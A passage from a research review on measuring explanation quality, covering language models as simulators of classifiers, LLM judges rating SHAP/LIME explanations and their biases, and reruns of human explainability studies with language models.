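Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that readers' predictions depend largely on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change them only slightly. Several other results fit this hypothesis. Different prompts to the same reader produced the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. Explicitly telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score. The quality of the explanation also mattered little. For a task with dentists,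 physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" contained words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both led to an average score of 0.712.

None of this proves that the readers ignored the explanations, which helped most clearly where the task was hard. On one dataset, readers had to separate emotions such as anger and annoyance, which the task model often confused. They also did worse there without explanations, so they had more room to improve. Task models with planted shortcuts might provide an even better test, because a reader who only solves the task would have no reason to make the model's errors.

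All four readers had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so they were much weaker than the best current models. A stronger reader might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task directly, so it might rely on the explanation even less. Repeating the experiment with stronger models would show which effect is larger.

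### Hiding the class names

To keep readers from solving the task directly, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A reader may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it doesn't know which label means surgeon. It has to work this out from the examples and explanations, and can only guess if it has neither.

Readers can also score well if an explanation reveals what the labels mean, because they can then go back to solving the task. To test for this kind of label leakage, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately useless explanation called "classes-as-concepts". It gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction, so if the task model predicts "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon".

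When the class names were visible, this explanation's average score differed by only 0.2 points from that of no explanation. When the names were hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than a sparse autoencoder, the best of the real methods. The useless explanation won because it linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", which is all a reader needs to classify biographies again.

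The sparse autoencoder's own lead over no explanation was therefore about 11.6 points, and much of that could also come from leakage. A reader who sees "Dentistry" and "teeth" under "Class_0" can easily guess what the label means. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because readers could still guess the label from synonyms and related words.

Poché and colleagues tested this baseline only against concept explanations. Highlighted words could also reveal what the hidden labels mean, though perhaps less, because the examples already show readers the full text and the predicted label. But when researchers include a large share of examples that the model misclassifies, the meaning of "Class_0" is harder to infer from the examples alone, and a highlight on "teeth" could then reveal it. A study of attributions with hidden labels should therefore include an explanation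 that only names the class, and should treat an attribution method's score as evidence of understanding only if the method beats that baseline.

### Training a model to be the reader

Researchers can train a model to predict the task model's outputs instead of prompting a language model to do it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared trained agents with people on several tasks to check that explanations which helped people also helped the agents. For forward simulation, it used Hase and Bansal's results.

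Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses a similar measure for highlighted text, in a chapter first published as a preprint in 2024. The task models decided whether one sentence follows from another, or whether evidence supports a claim. Sun trained two agent models to imitate each task model, one with highlights added to the input and one without. The score is the difference between the two agents' F1, an accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses. Highlighting pairs of related phrases worked best in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised F1 by as much as 7.9 points.

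The agents also received highlights for the test inputs, which Hase and Bansal deliberately withhold when they test people. Sun argues that this doesn't leak the answer because the highlighted words are already in the input, but which words are highlighted can depend on the prediction. If a film review contains both "charming" and "dull", for example, the attribution method might highlight whichever word supports the predicted class. An agent could then learn to read the prediction from the highlight without learning why the task model made it. Some of the 7.9 points could have come from this, and withholding the highlights at test time would show how much.

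A trained agent is also a poor guide to what people would learn from the highlights, because after thousands of examples it can find patterns that a person would not notice. The agent's gain shows that the highlights contain useful information, but a doctor or a loan applicant may not be able to use it.

### Controls for people and language models

Most of the controls that this measure needs apply to both kinds of reader.

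| Control | What it guards against | Needed in human studies? |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions without explanations | Good predictions based on knowledge of the task | Yes |
| Random features in place of the top-scoring ones | Gains from any extra text or highlighting | Yes |
| A large share of task-model errors | High scores from giving the true label | Yes |
| An explanation that only names the predicted class | Label leakage | Yes, if the class names are hidden |
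| Several model readers | Results that depend on one language model | No, but studies need enough people |

People remember earlier attempts, so their no-explanation baseline should use different questions. Each person can answer half of the questions with explanations and half without, with the halves swapped for the next person.

The random-feature baseline should look just like the real explanation. If the real explanation quotes one sentence, the random one should quote a sentence of similar length from the same passage. Otherwise, a gain over the baseline may come from the amount of text. This control matters as much for human readers as for language models, because a highlighted sentence can help people just by saving them a search through the passage.

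When many of the examples are errors, readers see the task model fail far more often than it would in practice. Their scores measure how well they can predict its behaviour, not how much they should trust it in daily use. Here too, researchers should report results separately for the task model's correct predictions and its errors. If half the examples are errors, a reader who matches half of each group scores 0.5, the same as a reader who always gives the true label.

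Gains are also hard to compare when readers start from different levels. A language model that predicts 95% of the outputs without explanations can gain at most 5 points, while a person who starts at 60% can gain up to 40. A smaller gain for the language model wouldn't show that it reads explanations less well. Studies should report each reader's accuracy with and without explanations, as well as the difference.

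Detecting a small gain takes many questions. Suppose an explanation changes whether a reader's answer is right on one question in five. With 100 questions, the standard error of the gain is about 4.5 points, so a true gain of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 900 questions. A language model can answer that many in minutes, but a human study would have to divide them among many people and account for the tendency of one person's answers to be similar.

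## Scoring explanations and interpretations by ratings

Measuring how well readers predict a task model's outputs can take hundreds of questions, so many studies collect ratings instead. Raters may score the explanation itself, such as how clear a SHAP plot is, or an interpretation, which is what a reader wrote after looking at the plot. The rater may be a person, an LLM judge or a network trained to predict people's ratings.

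A rater can grade an interpretation by checking it against the scores it describes, whereas ratings of explanations mostly measure plausibility. Researchers need ratings of interpretations to compare people and language models as readers, but most of the published evidence concerns ratings of explanations.

### A rubric for written interpretations

A good interpretation gets the values and signs right, stays within what the display covers, doesn't claim causes that the scores don't support, and states what remains uncertain. The table applies these criteria to the credit applicant with SHAP scores of 0.45 for loan length and 0.25 for account balance.

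| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Values and signs | "Both features raised the predicted risk, loan length by more." | "Account balance raised the predicted risk the most." |
| Scope | "Loan length had the higher score for this applicant." | "The model relies mainly on loan length." |
| No unsupported cause | "The chart doesn't show why loan length had this effect." | "Long loans are hard to keep up with, so the risk rose." |
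| Stated uncertainty | "The chart can't show what the model would predict without loan length." | "Without loan length, the predicted risk would be 0.45 lower." |

Researchers should report the four criteria separately, because a reader who copies every number correctly may still turn one applicant's scores into a general rule. They should also report how many of the features each text covers. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave language models the three features with the largest SHAP scores, then calculated the accuracy of the values, signs and ranks in the resulting text. Their calculation includes only features about which the text makes a checkable claim, so a text that describes one feature correctly and ignores the other two would score 100%.

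Van den Bulck and colleagues treated protected attributes separately. They had left them out of the task model's training data, so the attributes had no SHAP scores, and any mention of them came from the language model. Withholding a column is an easy way to test for unsupported content.

Software can do much of the checking of values and signs. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a language model extracts each feature's rank and sign from a written account for comparison with the SHAP scores. When the researchers randomly scrambled the ranks and signs, the check flagged every account. It also flagged 8 of 60 unscrambled accounts, but 7 of those contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, leaving one false alarm among 53 correct accounts. A random scramble usually changes several features at once, so a single reversed sign would be a harder test.

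LLM judges can miss omissions too. *Explingo* (2024) describes a grader that compares a written account with the SHAP scores. With an early prompt, the grader often missed it when an account left out a feature or its direction. To improve the accuracy prompt, the researchers wrote 50 examples at five levels of accuracy and compared the grader's marks with human ones.

An LLM judge can be very reliable when it has an answer key. For *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test of questions about scientific diagrams, three graduate students and an LLM judge marked the same answers against the correct ones. The judge matched the students' majority verdict 97.5% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.937, compared with 0.915 among the students.

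Scope, unsupported causal claims and uncertainty are harder to check because someone has to decide what each sentence claims. Two people should independently rate at least a sample of the texts, without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote each one. Giving people and models the same word limit and layout would make the source harder to guess.

### What GPT-5.4 rated highly

*XAI-Arena* uses an LLM judge to rate explanations directly. The researchers trained four types of task model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on artificial data and three real datasets on breast cancer, phone customers and house prices. They explained individual predictions with SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which lists changes to an input that would alter the prediction. To describe each task model as a whole, they used permutation importance, which measures how much performance falls when a column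 is shuffled, and partial dependence plots, which show how the prediction changes with one feature.

GPT-5.4 rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions: perceived simplicity, clarity, task adequacy, trust calibration, actionability, transparency, faithfulness and interpretability. Task adequacy means giving enough information to judge the prediction, and trust calibration means helping users trust the model neither too much nor too little. The full set contains 17,252 evaluations, each with eight ratings. In the 9,988 evaluations of explanations without plots, clarity had the highest average rating (5.70) and actionability the lowest (2.89).

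GPT-5.4 answered as four personas: machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user. It generally gave the lowest ratings as an end user. Its average simplicity rating was 1.84 points lower as an end user than as a developer, while its faithfulness and transparency ratings changed much less. The end-user prompt describes someone with no technical background who wants a clear, simple explanation, so GPT-5.4 may just have been following the description. The study didn't compare the personas with real developers, managers or end users.

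Adding a plot raised the average rating on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness, even though a bar chart of SHAP scores doesn't make the scores a more accurate account of the task model. GPT-5.4 may have given higher ratings because the presentation was fuller. Researchers who compare explanation methods with an LLM judge should therefore use the same format for every method.

The judge's prompt also named the explanation method and the type of task model. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, and differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 also rated explanations of logistic regression as more faithful and transparent than explanations of neural networks. These ratings may be sensible, but GPT-5.4 could have based them on the methods' reputations without examining the attribution scores. Swapping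 the names on some explanations would show how much the names affect the ratings.

The researchers compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with two kinds of technical measure. The first, which resembles comprehensiveness, removes features in order of importance and records how much the output changes. The ratings should rise with this measure, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.127).

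The second kind measures stability, or how similar the scores remain after small changes to the input. Its correlations with rated faithfulness were between 0.66 and 0.75. But GPT-5.4 saw one explanation at a time, so it could not observe stability. As the researchers acknowledge, part of the correlation may exist because SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. A judge that favoured the name "SHAP" would produce the same pattern.

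### The comparison with human raters

To compare GPT-5.4's ratings with people's, the researchers asked 48 online participants to rate six explanations of a single case from the phone-customer dataset. The main comparison used the four explanations without plots, which were a SHAP and a DiCE explanation for each of two task models. Averaging the ratings for each explanation on each dimension gave 32 pairs of scores, with one score in each pair from people and the other from GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.693, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

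This high correlation may overstate how much people and GPT-5.4 agree, because the 32 pairs combine eight dimensions with very different averages. If both rate clarity high and actionability low, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is better.

An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that both raters put the eight dimensions in the same order, with no overlap between the ratings for different dimensions. Within each dimension, they rank the four explanations in exactly opposite orders. The two ranks then differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, so the squared differences add up to 20 per dimension and 160 overall. The rank correlation is

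$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 160}{32 \times (32^2 - 1)} \approx 0.97$$

Raters could disagree about every pair of explanations and still have a correlation of 0.97, so the reported 0.693 is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can pick the explanation people prefer.

The correlations within single dimensions address that question, but each is calculated from only four explanations. They were 1 for simplicity and transparency, 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.632 for interpretability and 0.389 for clarity. Four items have 24 possible orders, so a rater who guessed would match people's order exactly 1 time in 24 and reach 0.8 or higher 1 time in 6. If the dimensions were independent, guessing would produce two perfect matches among eight only about 4% of the time. There may therefore be some real agreement, but it could be little more than a shared view of how SHAP and DiCE differ.

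For actionability, the correlation was −0.894, so GPT-5.4 nearly reversed people's ranking. In the full set of explanations, it rated DiCE as the most actionable method. If it did so here too, people must have found the SHAP explanations more useful for deciding what to do. A DiCE explanation in the study's example prompt suggests a possible reason. It lists changes that would alter the prediction that a customer will stay, including raising the customer's total charges from 221 to 8,285, which a manager could hardly act on.

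Other language models didn't always agree with GPT-5.4 either. The researchers gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. For interpretability ratings, the correlation was 0.673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.183 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral, and −0.015 between Claude and Mistral. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and Claude could partly reflect pooling the four personas used in the prompts. If two models both lower their ratings when told to answer as an end user, their pooled ratings will correlate to some extent, even if their ratings within each persona are unrelated.

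A better check would test, over many cases, whether the judge and people prefer the same explanation of the same prediction. *CBX-Bench* (2026) does this for concept-based explanations. It collected human judgments on 900 pairs of explanations and calculated, for each image, how many of people's shared preferences the judges' scores reproduced. It also used these human judgments to choose the best panel of judges. A panel chosen this way should have its accuracy measured on new pairs, because some of its lead over the other panels will be due to luck.

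### Biases of LLM judges

A judge can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Three biases matter most when an LLM judge scores interpretations by people and language models.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. According to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), verbosity bias affects multimodal judges more than position bias does. If a language model writes three paragraphs about a heatmap and a radiologist writes two sentences, a judge with verbosity bias will favour the language model's explanation. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Because judges differ in this way, a fixed penalty for length wouldn't solve the problem.

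The third is self-preference, where a judge favours text that it wrote. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that this is hard to measure because the judge's own text may actually be better. With an answer key, researchers can compare the judge's ratings of its own text and another writer's text with the same number of errors. They should also use a judge from a different developer than the model reader.

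Replacing the LLM judge with a person would not remove every bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges.

A convincing explanation can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct rejections as a judge fell from 40.6% without an explanation to 33.0% with explanations by GPT-5.4 mini and 26.0% with its own. Similarly, a judge given a fluent explanation of why a network focused on a wolf's face may not check whether the heatmap highlights the face.

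An LLM judge's agreement with people on one quality also doesn't reliably predict its agreement on another. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators on 192 trials and found agreement scores of 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility. A judge can rate both qualities from the text alone, without checking whether the text is true.

Researchers can test ratings more directly by planting errors. They take correct interpretations by human experts and language models, reverse the sign of one attribution in each, and see how far the ratings fall. If the ratings barely change, the judge is rewarding something other than accuracy. If they fall only for the experts' interpretations, the judge is overlooking the language models' errors.

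### Ratings of one's own understanding

Some studies ask people to rate their own understanding instead of the explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether text written by a multimodal model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raises such ratings. Each of the 128 participants saw seven displays, including a SHAP beeswarm plot, a LIME chart and a heatmap over a circuit board, both with and without the text. Half saw the version with text first. After each display, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model being explained worked and that they trusted its prediction.

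The text raised average perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were statistically significant. The median change was 0.143 points on each measure, or one extra point on one of the seven displays. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the text.

The gain in trust is less certain than the gain in understanding. People who see both versions can guess which one the researchers expect to work better, so Truss and colleagues also compared only the first set of displays that each person saw. The gain in understanding was still 0.35, but the gain in trust fell to 0.10 and was not distinguishable from zero. This comparison is less precise because it discards half the data.

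The study didn't test comprehension, so higher ratings could mean that people understood the displays better or only that they felt they did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Reading times give some reason to suspect that people only felt they understood better. The text for the circuit board has about 200 words, yet half of the participants spent less than 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Few people can read that fast, so many must have skimmed or skipped the text. The circuit board display still had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

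The same text also quoted success figures from the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues, as the prompt had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include any accuracy improvements that the source study reported. A participant could easily take these figures as a reason to trust the AI, although they describe how well inspectors worked with heatmaps. Two other texts mentioned performance. Excluding all three displays, the gains were 0.33 for understanding and 0.22 for trust, so the performance information explains little of the overall effect.

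The study also does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol explains displays as well as an expert. Truss and colleagues had experts write explanations, but used them only to choose the prompt and the language model. The participants never saw these explanations, and the appendix gives no scores for the comparison.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. A few questions about each display, such as which feature lowered the prediction, would test comprehension. A third version, with equally fluent text that reversed the signs of some attributions, would show whether the ratings depend on the text being accurate. If the false text raised perceived understanding as much as the accurate text did, the ratings would be useless for finding good interpretations.

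### Predicting people's ratings of saliency maps

Researchers can also train a network to predict how people would rate an explanation. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, using PASTA, a collection of 633,000 ratings by 24 people. The explanations covered 1,000 images and 20 methods, and included saliency maps and lists of concepts. Annotators answered six questions about them, such as whether an explanation was easy to understand. The first was whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, which is close to a definition of plausibility.

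For a saliency map, the PASTA-score uses a pretrained vision-language model to convert the image and its heatmap into numbers, and a small network then predicts the rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested it on images and explanation methods left out of its training data. The best rank correlation between the predictions and the most common human rating was 0.50 for the first question, but only 0.25 for ease of understanding.

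Individual annotators did much better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 for the same two questions. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own rating helped decide which rating was most common. Even so, the PASTA-score is only a rough substitute for human raters. In the 2024 preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared it with an earlier benchmark of three methods and described the rankings as consistent. The same method came last in both, but RISE ranked above Grad-CAM in the earlier benchmark and slightly below it on the PASTA-score.

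Changing a saliency method to get higher ratings can make its maps less faithful to the classifier. RISE makes a saliency map by hiding random parts of an image and recording how strongly the classifier still predicts the class. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed it to favour maps with a high PASTA-score, which predicts how people would rate them. For one image, using only the PASTA-score raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map highlighted areas that the original hadn't and left out others that it had.

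Faithfulness hardly changed for a second image, so the loss isn't inevitable. Choosing the map with the highest PASTA-score from those produced by several existing methods also left average faithfulness about the same. The risk of losing faithfulness is greatest when the ratings shape the map itself, because nothing then ties the map to the task model.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

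*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Participants saw 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave recommendations. It explained some recommendations with four pictures of similar plates and others with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

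The 65 participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates (3.68 compared with 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred the ingredient version overall. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both versions. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% of the time with ingredients. A designer who relied on ratings would therefore have chosen the version with which people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

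In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. Here the preference reversed, and 62% favoured the similar plates. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, so a simulatability test wouldn't have revealed the difference either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, so they prefer explanations that take less work. People who only have to make a decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 people made the food decisions while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

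People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, and they also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%), so the ratings were right about that comparison. But the ratings did not show which of the two types of explanation was better, which is what researchers usually want from them. Neither type was a feature attribution, so the size of the effect could be quite different for SHAP plots or heatmaps.

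Asking for ratings may also change how people read explanations. Someone who has to score a heatmap on eight dimensions will probably study it more closely than a busy doctor would. A study that needs both decisions and ratings should therefore collect all the decisions first or use separate groups. The same applies to language models, since a prompt that asks for both could make the model pay more attention to the explanation than it would when only making a decision.

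## Testing whether models reproduce the results of human studies

Researchers can test whether language models can stand in for human participants by rerunning a finished human study with models. In the reruns so far, models have usually ranked types of explanation in roughly the same order as people did. But some of the differences between explanation types in the human results are so small that repeating the study with new people could change the order. A model can also match the human order without reading the explanations the way people do.

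### One experiment, seven models

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, were the first to test whether language models reproduce the results of a human study of explanations. They gave seven models an experiment from *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), which used causal and counterfactual explanations, not feature attributions. Its 177 human participants had used a simulated app that judged either whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe to handle. Some participants got causal explanations, such as that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and others got counterfactual ones, such as that he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach.

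Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases and rated their confidence in each prediction. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted no more accurately after seeing them.

The rerun compared nine statistical results, three each for helpfulness, accuracy and confidence: whether the familiar topic made a difference, whether the type of explanation did, and whether the two interacted. Qwen2 72B and GPT-4o mini did best, matching the human results on six of the nine. All seven models agreed with people most on predictions and least on confidence. Agreement is easy to reach where people showed no effect, as with the effect of explanation type on accuracy, because a model that answers erratically will usually show no effect either.

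The set-up also mattered. Models tended to match people better, though less consistently, when their earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Averaging repeated runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. A researcher who tries several set-ups and reports only the best one will therefore overstate the agreement.

### Five studies, 14 models

Kenny and colleagues extended the approach to five human studies and 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In four of the studies, they ranked the conditions by each model's average score and calculated the rank correlation with the human ranking.

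| Task | What the study compared | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how likely you are to see a recommended film | Six conditions, including no explanation | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Learn to predict a system's decisions | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Judge whether a person earns over $50,000 | No AI, AI with LIME scores, AI with similar cases | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
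| Improve a diabetes classifier by editing its training data | Three explanation dashboards | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Rate your willingness to make changes to get a loan | Plans that need smaller or larger changes | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.31.

The loan figure measures how strongly a model preferred plans with smaller changes, not how closely its ratings agreed with people's ratings of the same plans. In the original study, by Tominaga and colleagues, people showed only a moderate preference for such plans. A model with a correlation of 0.76 may therefore be less like people than one with 0.5, yet it raises the overall average more.

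The film study gives the most informative ranking because it has six conditions. In the human data, five lie within 0.32 points of each other on a seven-point scale, and the sixth is about a point lower. A model that placed the worst condition last and ordered the others at random would average a correlation of about 0.43, so the models' 0.76 suggests that they also reproduced some of the smaller differences.

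### The two studies with attributions

The dashboard study, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), tested 70 healthcare workers. They had 15 minutes to improve a diabetes classifier by editing its training data, for example by dropping a column or excluding extreme values. One dashboard showed SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, another described the training data and its faults, and a hybrid combined the two.

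With the hybrid dashboard, 88.8% of participants improved the classifier, compared with 59.25% for the data dashboard and 40% for the SHAP dashboard. Final accuracy was significantly higher with the hybrid dashboard than with either of the others, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). The last two percentages don't fit the reported group sizes of 25 for the data dashboard and 27 for the SHAP dashboard. They equal 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25, so the paper may have swapped two of its figures.

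The language models received the feature importance scores as text. The scores came from the classifier's own record of how well each feature had helped it separate the training cases, not from SHAP. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive correlation with the human order, but only five had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the newer models, both had a correlation of −0.5.

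Kenny and colleagues also had a language model check 420 of the attempts for errors. It found that in 21% of them, the tested model's reasoning contradicted the numbers, rules or settings in its prompt. These attempts set a new best accuracy 9.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the rest. Because misreading the prompt made almost no difference to success, the task is a poor test of how well a model reads feature importance.

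The income task comes from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Half of the study's 26 participants judged incomes, and the other half judged people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI's prediction. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores, and each of the other eight came with two similar cases from the training data and their correct answers.

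On incomes, participants got 61.1% right without AI, 60.6% with LIME and 71.1% with similar cases. LIME came last by only half a point, and the standard errors were 2.9 points without AI and 4.2 with LIME. The percentages correspond to 127 correct answers out of 208 without AI and 63 out of 104 with LIME, so one more correct answer with LIME would have put it ahead of no AI.

In the rerun, four models matched the human order exactly and nine had a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 could mean either that a model swapped LIME and no AI, which are hardly distinguishable in the human data, or that it swapped similar cases and no AI, and so missed the study's main finding.

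Neither the original study nor the rerun had a condition that showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the comparison with the no-AI condition cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the LIME scores. People saw the scores as a bar chart, but the models got them as text, so neither rerun tested whether a language model can read a SHAP plot or a saliency map.

### When a model keeps the human order

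Kenny and colleagues explain how a model can get the order right even when its scores are far from people's. Let *H<sub>i</sub>* be people's average score in condition *i*, *M<sub>i</sub>* the model's average, and *e<sub>i</sub>* = *M<sub>i</sub>* − *H<sub>i</sub>* the model's error. For two conditions *i* and *j*,

$$M_i - M_j = (H_i - H_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

If people did better in condition *i*, the model will rank it higher whenever

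$$|e_i - e_j| < H_i - H_j$$

A model ranks two conditions in the same order as the human study if its errors in the two conditions differ by less than the gap between the human results. An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out, however large it is. If the errors differ by more than the human gap, the model still gets the order right as long as the difference widens the gap.

The teaching study shows how hard this condition can be to meet. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people learn to predict whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the drink-drive limit. Average accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with a plain statement of the decision, so the gaps from one to the next were only 2.2 and 2.4 points.

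If a model scores 20 points higher than people in every condition, the conditions rank in the same order for both. If it scores 20 points higher with causal explanations but only 17 points higher with counterfactual ones, its averages are 81.4% and 80.6%, and the order flips. Chance could produce such a difference, because with 300 questions per condition and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a single average is about 2.3 points. Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise, but the gaps are still small.

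The human order is uncertain too. Warren and colleagues found a significant trend across the three groups, but the only two groups that differed significantly were counterfactual explanations and the plain statement. The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.9 points for the 2.2-point gap between counterfactual and causal explanations. Even if the true gap were exactly 2.2 points, a repeat study of the same size would put causal explanations ahead about one time in eight. Kenny and colleagues treated the human order as fixed when they computed their confidence intervals, so the intervals leave out this uncertainty.

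Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more models reproduced the order of the human results when the difference between those results was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Using models in place of human participants should therefore work best for comparing very different kinds of explanation. It is riskier for comparing SHAP with LIME, or two colour schemes for the same heatmap, where any difference in human results is likely to be small.

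### How little three conditions can show

Three of the five human studies in the rerun had only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{3(3^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

where *d* is the difference between a condition's rank for people and its rank for the model. There are only six possible orders:

| Difference from the human order | Number of orders | Sum of squared differences | Correlation |
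|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring conditions swapped | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Top condition moved to the bottom, or bottom condition to the top | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Completely reversed | 1 | 8 | −1 |

A model that ordered the three conditions at random would correlate positively with the human order half the time and match it exactly one time in six. A positive result from one model on one study is therefore very weak evidence. XAI-Arena's correlations within single rating dimensions have a similar weakness.

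Results from 14 models are harder to dismiss. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, at least 12 would be positive less than 1% of the time. But the models worked from the same materials and learned from much of the same text, so their results aren't independent, and they could all be right or wrong for the same reason.

One such reason could be the amount of information in the prompt. In the teaching task, the plain condition had five labelled examples, and the counterfactual condition had the same five plus five labelled, altered versions. The causal condition added a sentence about one feature to each example. Someone who ranked the conditions by the amount of information they provided, without reading it, would score 1 on this study. The same rule would put the hybrid dashboard first and score at least 0.5 on the diabetes study. Researchers should report how well a simple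 rule like this does, because a model that can't beat it adds little.

### Ceilings and memorised answers

When the models judged professions from biographies, they did so well alone that an explanation could hardly help, which is called a ceiling effect. People got 60.0% right alone, 64.4% with LIME and 71.2% with similar cases. For a model that starts near the top, a difference the size of people's 4.4-point gain from LIME may shrink so much that random variation determines which condition scores higher.

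Kenny and colleagues made the income task their main test of reliance after seeing the models' high unaided accuracy. The choice is sensible, but it would be better to run the models without explanations first and then choose cases on which they do about as well as people.

Memorisation can also raise a model's unaided score. The income task used a well-known public dataset from the 1990s, and its answers may have been in the models' training data. Chen and colleagues' participants, in contrast, had judged profiles from 2018. Kenny and colleagues reply that memorised answers should raise accuracy equally in every condition and should not change the effect of the explanation, as long as accuracy can still improve.

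The reply is only partly convincing, because explanations can't improve accuracy on cases whose answers the model has memorized. If an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points on unfamiliar cases, but the model has memorized the answers to half of all cases, the overall gain is only 5 points. The order may stay the same, but random variation can reverse it more easily.

A model may also have memorized the results of the human study. To test this, Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the average ratings in Herlocker and colleagues' 2000 film study. The correlation between its answers and the real figures was only 0.21. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the study had no influence, and they tested only one model this way. A model could also do well by drawing on the field's general findings, such as that people tend to like counterfactual explanations, without having memorized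 any figures.

For the teaching task, Kenny and colleagues replaced the well-known formula for blood alcohol with an invented rule and unnamed features. This prevents the models from recalling the formula, but it also changes the task, because the original participants could use what they already believed about drinking, body weight and food. The best protection against memorised results is to collect the models' answers before the human results are public.

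### Stable answers can still be wrong

Kenny and colleagues also measured how many answers a model must give before its ranking of conditions becomes stable. They drew random samples from each model's results and checked how often pairs of conditions kept the same order as in the full data. On average, 93.4% of pairs did with samples of 100, and 96.7% with samples of 300. They suggest 100 as a starting point, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B needed many more.

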